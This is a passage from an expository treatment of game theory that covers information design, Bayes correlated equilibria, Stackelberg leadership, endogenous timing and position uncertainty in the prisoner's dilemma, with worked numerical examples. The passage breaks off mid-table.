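The designer now finds all the distributions that satisfy the constraints, then picks the best one. If V(a, θ) is her payoff, she chooses ν to maximise Σ V(a, θ) ν(a, θ), subject to the obedience constraints, the prior, and the requirement that no probability is negative. The objective and the constraints are linear in ν, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly when it is not too large. With two firms, two actions each and two states, there are only eight unknown probabilities.

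Suppose a government wants as many firms as possible to invest, and that out of 200 occasions, 100 are good and 100 are bad. It recommends investment to both firms on all the good occasions. If ε is 0.1, each firm earns 0.65 on each of these, or 65 altogether. A firm will obey the recommendations as long as it doesn't lose more than 65 on the bad occasions. On a bad occasion, a firm that invests loses 1 if it invests alone and 0.9 if its rival invests too. The government therefore does best to recommend investment to both firms together, and it can do this on 65/0.9, or about 72, of the bad occasions. Since both firms always receive the same recommendation, the government may as well announce it publicly.

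If ε is −0.1, each firm earns only 45 in total on the good occasions, and on a bad occasion it loses 1 if it invests alone and 1.1 if both invest. The government now does best by having the firms invest on different bad occasions. It recommends investment to firm 1 alone on 45 of them, to firm 2 alone on another 45, and to neither on the last 10. The recommendations have to be private, so that a firm told to invest doesn't know whether the state is good or whether its rival is investing. If it knew that its rival was staying out, it would realise that the state was bad and stay out too.

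The table compares the two approaches. It gives the number of bad occasions, out of 100, on which the government can get each firm to invest:

| Extra payoff if both invest (ε) | Both firms always hear the same | As little overlap as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| 0 | 55 | 55 |
| −0.1 | 40.9 | 45 |

When ε is negative but close to 0, the government can get each firm to invest on more than half of the bad occasions, so both must sometimes invest on the same one. If ε is −0.02, for instance, each firm invests on about 53 of the 100 bad occasions, and both invest on about 6. In the simpler solution, the firms never invest on the same bad occasion. Bergemann and Morris state the range for this solution the wrong way round, which would make one of the probabilities negative. Oyama gives both cases correctly.

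One can prove that no information structure beats these numbers without examining each structure. When ε is 0.1, the proof gives each result a score equal to the number of firms that invest plus 20/9 times the two firms' average payoff. In a bad state, the score is 0 if both firms invest or neither does, and negative if only one does. In a good state, it is highest when both invest, at about 3.44. The two states are equally likely, so the average score is at most 1.72. An obedient firm can't lose money on average, because it could always stay out, so the average number of investing firms can't exceed the average score. The public recommendation reaches this limit of 1.72, with two firms investing in good states and an average of 1.44 in bad ones.

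The multiplier 20/9 comes from the dual of the linear programme, a companion problem that finds a multiplier for each constraint. Smolin and Yamashita use this idea in dual certification, their method for harder information design problems. They show, for example, that when the values at stake are interdependent and normally distributed, the designer should disclose a linear function of them.

The solution for a positive ε depends on the players settling on the designer's preferred equilibrium. After the public recommendation to invest, a firm that invests breaks even if its rival also invests, but loses 0.1 on average if its rival stays out. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both firms to ignore the recommendation.

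### What the designer wants from correlation

In these examples the government links or separates the firms' signals only to make them more willing to obey. A designer can also care directly about whether the firms invest on the same occasions. Suppose ε is 0 and the government wants at least one firm to invest. It can recommend investment to both firms in a good state and to one firm, chosen by a coin toss, in a bad state. A firm that hears "invest" then puts the probability of a good state at 2/3 and expects to earn 2/3 × 0.55 − 1/3, or about 0.03, so it obeys, and at least one firm always invests. With public signals, at least one firm would invest at most 77.5 percent of the time, because both firms would have the same reason to stay out.

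With several players, even a designer who cares only about their welfare may want to hide information from them, whereas a designer who shares a single decision-maker's interests would reveal everything. Suppose ε is 0 and each firm's investment is worth 2 to the other firm. This benefit doesn't affect either firm's own decision, because neither controls what the other does. If both firms learn the state, they invest only when it is good, and each gets 1.275 on average. If the government instead uses recommendations that lead each firm to invest in all good states and 55 percent of bad ones, each gets 1.55. The firms are better off with less information because each invests more often, which helps the other.

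When firms compete in quantities, a designer has a reason to use private signals. Bergemann and Morris describe a market in which many firms choose their outputs without knowing how strong demand will be. Total profit is higher when total output follows demand, but each firm would rather produce more when the others produce less. For some parameters, the industry does best when each firm gets its own noisy signal of demand, with errors that are independent across firms. The firms' outputs then follow demand to some extent without moving closely together. The industry would also profit from lower output on average, but changing the firms' information can't lower it here.

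These results make it hard to argue that more public information is always better. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of several decades of work on incentives and control, cites a result that a more precise public signal can reduce welfare when people strongly want to coordinate.

### What players already know

A player's own knowledge limits the designer by adding obedience constraints. Suppose the single firm has a private forecast that is correct with probability q in either state. The firm invests if it thinks the probability of a good state is at least 1/1.55, or about 0.645. If q is 0.6, neither forecast would change its decision, so the government can still achieve everything it could with an uninformed firm.

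If q is 0.9, a firm with a favourable forecast puts the probability of a good state at 0.9 and would invest without any help. A firm with an unfavourable forecast puts it at 0.1. The most the government can do then is raise this to 0.645 some of the time, and since beliefs must average to 0.1, it can do so only 15.5 percent of the time. The two forecasts are equally likely, so the firm invests at most 57.75 percent of the time overall. A designer who wanted to prevent investment would face a similar limit. The range of investment rates that information can produce narrows as the forecast improves:

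| Accuracy of the firm's own forecast | Lowest investment rate | Highest investment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or less | 0% | 77.5% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 58% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Better information has two effects in a game. It lets players adapt their actions to more facts, which makes new outcomes possible, and it gives them more reasons to refuse a recommendation, which rules outcomes out. For players who all want the same thing, only the first effect matters, so better information can only help them. A designer who can give players any information she likes can already produce the first effect herself, so better information that players have from other sources can only rule out outcomes she could otherwise bring about.

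Bergemann and Morris work out exactly which information structures count as more informative in this sense. With one player, they get the ordering that the statistician David Blackwell gave in the early 1950s, in which one experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to the first reproduces the second. With several players, they use an ordering called individual sufficiency, in which one structure ranks above another if giving players more information and removing redundancies can turn the lower into the higher. More information in this sense shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria in every base game. If one structure doesn't rank above another, then in some base game the first permits an outcome that the second rules out.

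Individual sufficiency orders information by what each player knows individually. Suppose two players each see a different coin, each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails in either state, and the coins match only when the state is good. Together the players could work out the state, but neither learns anything from their own coin about the state or the other player's beliefs. Under this ordering, they are no better informed than players who see nothing, and what they see doesn't limit the designer at all.

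So far the designer has been able to adapt her recommendations to what the players privately know. If she can't observe that information, she can ask the players to report it, but then her recommendations must meet further constraints so that the players have reason to report honestly. If she can't ask them either, her signals can depend only on the state.

### Choosing beliefs about beliefs

For a single decision-maker, the designer could choose a distribution of posterior beliefs and then find the smallest concave function above her payoff. Mathevet and colleagues extend this method to several players. To predict what a player will do, the designer now needs to know what the player believes about the state, what the player believes about the other players' beliefs, what the player thinks they believe about everyone else's, and so on. This complete list is called a belief hierarchy, and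 the designer chooses a distribution of hierarchies.

The two investment designs differ in what a firm believes about its rival's beliefs, as well as about the state. When ε is 0.1, a firm that hears "invest" puts the probability of a good state at 0.58 and is certain that its rival does too. When ε is −0.1, the firm is more optimistic about the state, at 0.69, but less sure of what its rival thinks, because it sees a 31 percent chance that its rival knows the state is bad.

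The designer can't choose belief hierarchies freely. Each player's beliefs about the state must average to the prior, and players must also be right, on average, about what the others believe. For example, a designer can't persuade firm 1 that firm 2 usually knows the state is bad if firm 2 rarely finds this out. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* contrasts these restrictions with reflexive games, in which the person in charge can give players an inconsistent or false picture of the situation.

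Within these limits, the designer can separate what is common knowledge from what players know privately. A public announcement puts the players in one of several situations, and in each of them private signals may still give them different beliefs. The designer can find the highest payoff she can get from private signals in each situation, then choose how often each situation occurs. As with one player, this last choice amounts to finding the smallest concave function above a payoff function.

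The main advantage of the belief-based method is that it doesn't assume the players will choose the designer's favourite equilibrium. Merging signals into recommendations can create bad equilibria that the original signals had ruled out, so a designer who worries about those can't rely on recommendations alone. Mathevet and colleagues' results hold under various rules for selecting outcomes, including adversarial selection, and various theories of how players reason.

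The drawback is that hierarchies have infinitely many levels, and Bergemann and Morris caution that the method may not help find a solution unless the problem has some special structure. They describe an example with such structure from Mathevet and colleagues. A manager wants to influence a worker, who cares what a supervisor will do, while the supervisor cares only about the state. The supervisor's action depends only on the supervisor's belief about the state, so the worker needs only beliefs about the state and about the supervisor's belief. Although the manager doesn't care what the supervisor does, she gains by informing the supervisor in a way that makes the worker more willing to cooperate with her.

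### Information about earlier moves

When players move in stages, a designer can also choose what they learn about one another's past actions. The chair of a committee that votes in turn, for example, could reveal all the earlier votes, only the running total, or nothing. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, the published version of their paper, begin with an example in which this kind of information does all the work. Player 1 chooses T or B, and then player 2 chooses L or R without having seen player 1's choice. There is no uncertain state. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are these:

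| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table is the strategic form of the game. It lists the payoffs for every combination of strategies but leaves out the order of moves. In the table, B is better than T for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 should therefore expect B and reply with R, and both players get 1. Recommendations made before the game starts cannot change this, because player 1 would disobey any recommendation to play T.

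Showing player 2 the first move raises both payoffs to 2, but a designer who wants to maximise player 1's payoff can do better by revealing less:

1. Before the game, the designer tosses a coin and privately tells player 1 to play T or B, each with probability 1/2.
2. Player 1 moves, and the designer observes the move.
3. If player 1 obeyed, the designer sends player 2 the signal "L". If not, she sends "R".

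When player 2 receives "L", player 2 knows that player 1 obeyed, but not whether player 1 chose T or B. The two are equally likely, so playing L gives player 2 an average of 1, the same as playing R, and player 2 has no reason to disobey. If player 1 is told to play B, obeying yields 3, the highest payoff in the game. If player 1 is told to play T, obeying yields 2, while switching to B would cause the designer to send "R" and leave player 1 with 1. If player 2 did receive "R", player 2 could reasonably suspect that player 1 had switched to B, and R would then be the best reply. When both players obey, player 1 gets 5/2 on average and player 2 gets 1.

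No information structure can give player 1 more than 5/2. Player 2 can always get at least 1 by playing R. In each of the four cells of the table, player 1's payoff plus half of player 2's is at most 3, so the same is true of their average payoffs. Since player 2 gets at least 1 on average, player 1 gets at most 3 − 1/2 = 5/2.

The strategic form gives the wrong answer because it holds player 2's signal fixed when player 1 considers switching from T to B. In the actual game, player 2's signal comes later and can depend on what player 1 did. Makris and Renou confirm this by reversing the order of moves while keeping the same table. If player 2 moves first, player 1 then chooses B whatever has happened, so player 2 protects herself with R, and every information structure produces (1, 1). Information can therefore have quite different effects in two games with the same strategic form.

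This works only if the designer can observe player 1's move. If she had to ask player 1 what he played, he could choose B when told to play T, report T and get 3. Makris and Renou point out that a mediator who relies on the players' reports can therefore achieve only (1, 1) in this game.

When two players move in turn and there is no uncertain state, the designer can achieve an outcome by choosing what the players learn if and only if it meets two conditions. First, every signal to player 2 must recommend a best reply to what player 2 then believes about player 1's move. Second, every recommendation to player 1 must give an expected payoff at least as high as the most player 1 could guarantee against the worst possible response. The designer can threaten that response because, if player 1 disobeys, the designer can send player 2 a signal that leads to it. Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of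 1 by playing B, so the designer can give player 1 any payoff from 1 to 5/2.

Makris and Renou's general theorem covers any finite number of stages, players and states. They consider every game that differs from the base game only in giving players additional signals, and prove that the equilibrium outcomes of all these games are exactly the multistage Bayes correlated equilibria of the base game. In the multistage definition, a mediator who knows everything that has happened so far makes new recommendations at every stage, and players who have always obeyed must want to go on obeying. The same equivalence holds for versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also require players to behave sensibly after unexpected events.

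Recommending complete strategies at the start would do just as well in one important case. This case has two conditions: chance settles all states and original signals at the first stage, even if players see their signals only later, and everyone observes all past actions. The example fails the second condition because player 2 doesn't see player 1's move in the base game.

Additional signals can reveal only what has already happened. In another example, a player chooses action 0 or 1 and then succeeds or fails by chance. Action 0 succeeds half the time and action 1 a sixth of the time, so the player does best by choosing 0. Now suppose the player receives one of two equally likely messages before choosing. After the first, action 0 always succeeds and action 1 never does. After the second, action 0 never succeeds and action 1 succeeds a third of the time. Each action's average success rate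 is the same as before, but a player who chooses 0 after the first message and 1 after the second succeeds two thirds of the time. Makris and Renou exclude messages like these because they change how actions cause results, which is part of the base game. The same messages could count as information if, before the player moved, chance had already determined which actions would succeed.

An analyst can use the theorem to test explanations of behaviour. Suppose she sees a person make a series of choices about a fixed but unknown state, and knows the person's payoffs but not what they learned along the way. Makris and Renou show exactly when some pattern of information could explain the choices. For a single choice, the condition is that no other action, or random mixture of actions, would have been better in every state. For a series, it is that no plan for deviating over the whole series would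 have been better whatever the state and whatever the person learned later.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the duopoly

Information can't help the two prisoners if they choose at the same time. If T, the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, is 8, a player who hears "cooperate" gives up 3 by obeying when the other player cooperates and 10 when the other defects. The obedience constraint is therefore

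−3 ν(cooperate, cooperate) − 10 ν(cooperate, defect) ≥ 0.

Probabilities can't be negative, so both of these must be 0. No player ever cooperates, and mutual defection is the only Bayes correlated equilibrium. If T is 12, the first coefficient becomes −7 and the conclusion is the same. In the example from Makris and Renou, player 1 also had an action that was better in every column of the table. The designer could get around this because player 2 moved later and wanted to reply differently to different actions. The prisoners choose at the same time, so there is no earlier action to reveal.

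The duopoly gives the same answer for a different reason, since neither firm has an output that is best whatever its rival does. A firm's expected profit depends on its rival's output only through the average, y, so a firm that follows its recommendation must be producing 5(1 − y)/6, or nothing if y is above 1. Output can't be negative, so no firm would follow a recommendation to produce more than 5/6, or about 0.833. Each firm can therefore expect its rival to produce at most 0.833, and will produce at least 0.139 itself. Neither will then produce more than 0.718, and so neither will produce less than 0.235. Each step shrinks the range of possible outputs by a sixth. Only an output of 5/11 survives every step, so the firms end up at the Cournot outcome whatever signals they receive before they choose.

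## Choosing who moves first when earlier moves are seen

Signals can't shift the duopoly from the Cournot outcome of 5/11 each, but changing the order of moves can. Suppose firm 1 chooses its output first and can't revise it, and firm 2 sees that output before choosing its own. Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this arrangement in 1934, and economists call firm 1 the Stackelberg leader and firm 2 the follower.

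If the leader produces x, the follower's best response is 5(1 − x)/6 when x is at most 1, and nothing when x is larger. Putting this response into the leader's profit gives, for x up to 1,

U(x) = x − 5x(1 − x)/6 − 0.6x² = x/6 + 7x²/30.

The leader's profit rises until x = 1. At that point the follower stops producing, so any further output lowers the leader's profit. The leader therefore produces 1 and earns 0.4, more than three times its Cournot profit, while the follower earns nothing. The price falls slightly, from 3.09 to 3, so customers gain too.

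An output of 1 is just enough to keep the follower out, because it lowers the price to 3, the cost of the follower's first unit. If the follower were certain to stay out, the leader would rather produce 5/6 and earn 0.417. But a follower that saw an output of 5/6 would produce 0.139, and the leader would earn only 0.301. The leader would therefore like to cut its output once the follower has decided to produce nothing, but if it could, the follower would foresee the cut and enter. Going first is valuable here only because the follower can see the leader's output and the leader can't change it afterwards. Bizzotto and colleagues study leaders that can rule out some outputs in advance without committing to one exact output.

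### Who gains from going first

At the Cournot outcome, a small change in the leader's output has almost no direct effect on its own profit, since 5/11 is already its best response. But the follower cuts its output by 5/6 of a unit for each extra unit the leader makes. Each unit the follower cuts raises the price by 1, which adds 5/11 to the leader's profit because the leader sells 5/11 units. The leader's profit therefore initially rises by 5/6 × 5/11, or about 0.38, per extra unit it makes.

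In other games too, this rate is the slope of the follower's best response times the effect of the follower's action on the leader's payoff. If the product is positive, the leader does more than it would in simultaneous play, and if it is negative, the leader does less. The follower gains or loses according to whether it likes that change. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, work through the combinations, assuming that each version of the game has only one equilibrium. When both players are affected in the same way, there are four cases:

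| | Best responses slope down | Best responses slope up |
|---|---|---|
| **Each is hurt when the other does more** | Output of rival firms: leader produces more, follower loses | Arms spending of enemies: leader spends less, follower gains |
| **Each is helped when the other does more** | Gifts to a shared cause: leader gives less, follower loses | Prices of rival firms: leader charges more, follower gains |

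The follower can gain more than the leader. Suppose two sellers of similar products have no costs, and each sells 1 − p + q/2 units when its own price is p and its rival's is q. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 0.667 and earn 0.444. A seller that sets its price first charges 0.714, because it knows the rival will respond by raising its own price, though by less. The rival charges 0.679. The leader then earns 0.446 and the follower 0.460. Both earn more than in simultaneous play, but each would rather go second, so the game has a second-mover advantage. The quantity duopoly has a first-mover advantage, with 0.4 for the leader and 0 for the follower.

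In both examples the follower earns either more than the leader or less than in simultaneous play. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that this holds whenever the game is symmetric and has a single symmetric equilibrium, and a player who responds optimally always gains, or always loses, when the other does more.

In the price example, if the leader charged less than the simultaneous price, the follower would be worse off than in simultaneous play. If the leader charges more, the follower could copy that price, and both would earn the same. But undercutting raises the follower's profit and lowers the leader's, so the follower undercuts and must earn more than the leader.

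### Whether commitment can hurt the leader

The leader in the duopoly can't do worse than in the Cournot outcome, because it can always produce 5/11, and the follower will then produce 5/11 too. In other games, having to commit to a single action can hurt a player. In matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whoever has to show a coin first always loses. But a player who could commit to tossing the coin after the other had chosen would win half the time, as in simultaneous play.

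In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) study games in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy and the follower sees the probabilities but not the result of the draw. They prove that in finite two-player games the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as the same player's payoffs in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game.

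The leader's best payoff from committing is at least as high as the leader's payoff in any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommendation to the follower goes with some distribution of the leader's actions, and the recommended action is a best response to that distribution. The leader's payoff is an average over these recommendations, so at least one of them gives the leader at least that average. The leader can commit to the distribution that goes with that recommendation and let the follower respond. This also covers Nash equilibria, since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium.

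The words "as a set" matter when the follower is indifferent. Suppose the leader has only one action, and the follower has two equally good replies, one giving the leader 0 and the other 1. Any payoff to the leader from 0 to 1 is then possible in equilibrium, whether or not the leader goes first. The theorem compares these whole ranges, which are the same in both games. Comparing single equilibria could make leading look harmful, if the one from the simultaneous game gives the leader 1 and the one from the leadership game gives 0.

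Such cases are rare. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) explain in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* that the leader can usually break a tie by shifting the probabilities very slightly, so the leader's equilibrium payoff is unique for almost all payoffs. They also show that, in games without special ties, a leader who can do better than in every Nash equilibrium needs a mixed strategy to get the highest possible payoff. In the two-stage example from Makris and Renou, player 1 gets 2 by visibly choosing T. If player 1 could visibly commit to a fair coin toss between T and B, player 2 would still be willing to play L, and player 1 would get 5/2, the same as with the designer's best signals.

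Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail with three or more players, because the followers can use the leader's commitment to coordinate with each other. For example, a man wants to avoid two friends who care only about meeting each other, and each of the three chooses between two cafés. He gets 0 if the friends meet in the café he is in, and 1 otherwise. If everyone chooses at the same time, the friends may settle on one café while he goes to the other, which gives him 1, or they may fail to coordinate and each pick a café at random, which gives him 3/4. But if he has to commit first, the friends can agree to meet wherever he is more likely to be. His best option is then to toss a fair coin, which gives him only 1/2, less than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

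### Prisoners and contributors

Letting one player move first, in view of the other, doesn't change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. The second player still does better by defecting, whatever the first did. The first player foresees this and defects too, because cooperating would yield −10. Both get 0, as in simultaneous play. The first player can't influence the second's choice, so committing to a coin toss wouldn't help either.

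When people contribute to something that benefits all of them, letting them see earlier contributions before giving can make the outcome worse. Hal Varian showed this in 1994 for two people who decide how much to give to a public good. Suppose Anna's benefit from a total of G is 3 ln G, Ben's is 2 ln G, and each pays for what they give. Anna then wants the total to reach 3 and Ben wants it to reach 2, and each will give only the difference between their preferred total and what the other has given.

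If they give at the same time, Anna gives 3 and Ben gives nothing. If Ben goes first, he gives nothing and Anna again gives 3. But if Anna goes first, she gives nothing, because Ben will then give 2. Her payoff is then 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, compared with 0.30 if she gives 3 herself. The total given falls from 3 to 2, further below the 5 that would maximize the sum of their payoffs. In simultaneous play, Anna can't credibly refuse to give, because Ben knows she would want to give 3 if he gave nothing, but going first lets her make her refusal irreversible.

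With these benefit functions, Anna gives nothing unless she values the good more than e (about 2.72) times as much as Ben does. Varian proved more generally that, if both people want more of the public good and more of everything else when they become richer, the total given is never higher when they give one after the other than when they give simultaneously.

An organiser who must have people give in turn should therefore let the person who values the good least go first. Varian found that an auction for first place would produce this order. Anna would pay up to 1.78 to go first, while Ben would pay up to 2.81, because he has more to lose if he is the one left to give.

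The argument relies on Anna knowing how much Ben wants the good. If she isn't sure, giving nothing is risky. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) shows that this caution can make the expected total higher in sequential play than in simultaneous play when people's valuations are private and independent. An experiment using Varian's set-up, *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009), did find lower totals when people gave in sequence.

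### Letting the players choose when to move

So far the designer has imposed the order of moves. If the players choose it themselves, they may undo a sequence the designer wanted or create one the designer hadn't planned. Hamilton and Slutsky proposed two models of this choice in 1990. In the first, known as observable delay, each player announces whether they will move early or late. After both have announced, they must choose their actions in the announced order. If they announced the same time, they play the simultaneous game.

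The choice then depends on a comparison of payoffs already worked out. This table gives a firm's profit in the two examples:

| | Quantities: go early | Quantities: go late | Prices: go early | Prices: go late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival goes early** | 0.124 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| **Rival goes late** | 0.4 | 0.124 | 0.446 | 0.444 |

When firms choose quantities, each does better by moving early whatever its rival does, so both move early, neither leads, and they end up at the Cournot outcome. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005) tested this prediction in *Endogenous timing in duopoly* and found that many subjects chose to move late. When firms choose prices, each wants to move at a different time from its rival. There are two equilibria without randomisation, each with a different firm as leader, and the firms disagree about which is better.

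Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann extend the model to games in which one player's best response slopes up and the other's slopes down. In a contest for a prize, for instance, the favourite tries harder when the underdog does, but the underdog tries less when the favourite tries harder. Their theorem implies that the underdog will go first. The favourite sees the underdog making less effort and relaxes too, so both save effort. If the favourite went first, it would try harder to discourage the underdog, so the underdog would rather they moved at the same time.

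Hamilton and Slutsky's second model, the action commitment game, is riskier. A firm that moves early must fix its quantity or price without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, while a firm that waits sees whatever its rival has fixed. In the duopoly, if one firm commits to 1 and the other waits, neither wants to change its plan, but if both commit to 1, each loses 0.6. In another equilibrium, both firms commit early to the Cournot output of 5/11. This equilibrium is fragile because waiting is never worse than committing to 5/11 and is sometimes better.

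That leaves two equilibria, each with a different leader. When the firms are identical, nothing in the game favours either equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, give one firm lower costs and choose between the equilibria using John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion of risk dominance. This criterion selects the equilibrium that is less risky for players who aren't sure which one the others expect.

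In one example, the price is a constant minus total output, and that constant exceeds firm 1's unit cost by 9 and firm 2's by 10. If its rival waits, firm 1 earns 0.89 more by leading than by waiting too, and firm 2 earns 1.68 more. If both commit to their leader quantities, firm 1 loses 2, while firm 2 still earns 2.75. Firm 2 leads because it gains more from committing and earns more if both commit. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that this also holds in the full game, where firms can commit to any quantity.

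*Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) finds that the low-cost firm also leads when firms set prices, even though following is then the better role. The high-cost firm gains more from following, so it holds out longer, and the low-cost firm gives in. This result is more delicate, because the same criterion would pick the high-cost firm as leader if each firm could choose only between waiting and its own leader price. *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership* (Karp, Schmidt and Streekstra, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about elections, using a different model in which candidates can announce a policy at any moment. Going second is an advantage, yet the stronger candidate often announces first, with a policy closer to the status quo.

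### When the follower might misread the first move

All of this assumes that the follower sees the first move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argues that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the leader's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has these payoffs, with the leader's first:

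| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

In simultaneous play, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower also plays C and both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's action before choosing, he copies it, so the leader plays S and gets 5.

Suppose the follower sees a signal that matches the leader's action 99 percent of the time. If he is certain that the leader will play S, he will treat a signal of "C" as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then get 6 by switching to C, so the follower can't be right to expect S. If he is certain that the leader will play C, he ignores a signal of "S" and plays C, so the leader has no reason to play S. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is therefore the simultaneous outcome, which gives the leader 4.

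This argument does not depend on the signal's accuracy, and would hold even if the signal were right 99.99 percent of the time. It also applies to the duopoly. If every signal could occur after every output, a follower that was certain the leader would produce 1 would stay out whatever signal it saw, so the leader would cut its output to 5/6.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. The follower ignores the signal only because he is already certain what the leader will do. If the leader sometimes plays C, a signal of "C" might be true, so the follower has a reason to pay attention to it.

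In the example, the follower prefers S when he thinks the probability that the leader played S is above 1/2. Suppose the leader plays S with probability 0.99. The follower then sees "C" after a real C with probability 0.01 × 0.99, and after a misread S with probability 0.99 × 0.01. These are equal, so he is indifferent after "C" and can randomise. After "S" he is almost certain that the leader played S, so he plays S too. If he responds to "C" by playing C about 51 percent of the time, the leader gets about 4.99 from either action, almost the full 5, and is willing to randomise as required.

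Such an equilibrium exists in this example whenever the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, and in it the leader plays S with probability equal to the signal's accuracy. As the noise disappears, play approaches the Stackelberg outcome. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that the games Bagwell considered always have a mixed equilibrium of this kind when the noise is small.

The reply shows only that the advantage can survive noise. With 99 percent accuracy, the example has a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays S only 1 percent of the time and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore add a theory of equilibrium selection, which picks the equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. Without that theory, leading is worth almost as much as it is without noise in one equilibrium and almost nothing in the other two. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an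 experiment with a similar game, in which experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

The reply needs a qualification when there are more than two players. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, for almost all payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small. That outcome may not be the one the designer wanted, and for some special payoffs there may be no such outcome.

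A similar difficulty arises when the follower has to pay to see the leader's move. If he is certain what the leader will do, he won't pay to look, so the leader can't influence him by moving first. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including the quantity duopoly, even a small cost of looking brings payoffs back to what they would be if the follower couldn't see the leader's move at all. The leader's advantage returns if players occasionally make mistakes, and are less likely to make those that lower their payoffs more, because the follower can then learn something by looking.

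The result also depends on what information the follower can buy. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower in a contest pay for a more or less precise signal of the leader's move, and finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. A designer who wants the leader to have influence can publish the first move where the follower will see it without effort or error, which avoids relying on any of these equilibria.

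## Hiding players' places in the order of moves

Letting the second player see the first move gives a duopoly leader its advantage, but in the prisoner's dilemma both players still defect. Adding players doesn't help if they all know their places in the order. Suppose ten people choose in turn and each sees every earlier choice. The tenth has nobody left to influence and defects. The ninth can't change what the tenth will do, so the ninth defects too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier player, back to the first.

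This argument starts from a player who knows that she moves last. A player who might be first or last has to allow for the chance that others will see her choice and respond to it. Economists call this position uncertainty: players move in sequence without knowing their place in the order.

### Reporting defections and nothing else

In *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma*, Nishihara (1997) showed that position uncertainty can make cooperation an equilibrium even if everyone moves only once. A random draw sets the order, and nobody learns their place. Before moving, each player learns only whether anyone has already defected.

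Salcedo illustrates the two-player case with a story about a lawyer. Two suspects hire the same lawyer, who schedules and attends their meetings with the prosecutor. The lawyer picks the order of the meetings at random and advises each client to stay silent, or to confess if the other already has. The lawyer tells them nothing else. A client who is advised to stay silent may be going first, or second after a partner who stayed silent.

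Suppose both players plan to cooperate unless they hear of a defection. A player who hears of none is equally likely to be first or second, and on the recurring numbers her payoffs are:

| | She is first | She is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Defect** | 0 | T | T/2 |

If a player moves first and defects, the other player hears about it and defects too, so she gets 0. If she moves second and defects, the other player has already cooperated and can't take it back, so she gets T. When T is 8, defecting yields 4 on average, less than the 5 she gets if both cooperate, so she cooperates. When T is 12, defecting yields 6 on average and cooperation fails. The limit is T = 10, where the gain from defecting against a cooperator, T − 5, equals the 5 that each player would lose if both defected.

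The threat behind this is credible, because a player who learns of a defection gets 0 by defecting and −10 by cooperating. The lawyer's silence matters just as much, because the second client would confess and collect the payoff T if he knew that the first had kept quiet. Vyrastekova and Funaki (2018), in *Cooperation in a sequential dilemma game*, point out that in theory players free-ride both when they know everything about the order and earlier choices and when they know nothing about them.

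Favouring one player in the draw doesn't sustain full cooperation when T is 12. If player 1 goes first with probability p, player 1 can get at least 12(1 − p) by always defecting, and player 2 can get at least 12p the same way. These add up to 12, so at least one player can get 6 or more, which is more than the 5 from cooperating.

### The condition with more players

Nishihara, in *The Effectiveness of Information Structures for Cooperation in an n-Person Prisoners' Dilemma with Sequential Moves*, a later paper in Japanese, gives the condition for any number of players. Let f(C, k) be a player's payoff from cooperating when k of the others cooperate, and f(D, k) the payoff from defecting. The game is an n-player prisoner's dilemma if defecting always pays more for a given k, if everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, and if both payoffs rise with k. Full cooperation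 is then an equilibrium if, for every player,

f(C, n − 1) ≥ [f(D, 0) + f(D, 1) + … + f(D, n − 1)] / n.

The right-hand side is the average payoff from defecting. A player who defects stops all later cooperation, so only the players who moved earlier cooperate. Their number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1.

The condition does not necessarily get harder to meet as the group grows. Suppose each of n people plays a separate prisoner's dilemma with every other person and must make the same choice in all of them. Cooperating yields 5(n − 1) and defecting yields T(n − 1)/2 on average, so the limit on T is again 10 for any group size.

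Nishihara also proves that, when the order is uniformly random, no other information would support full cooperation under a weaker condition. A player can defect whatever she is told. Everyone who moved before her will have cooperated, and at worst everyone after her will defect. Defecting therefore guarantees her at least the average on the right-hand side, and if that is more than f(C, n − 1), no information given to the players can keep her cooperating.

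When the condition fails, some of the players may still cooperate. Take three players with these payoffs:

| Others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
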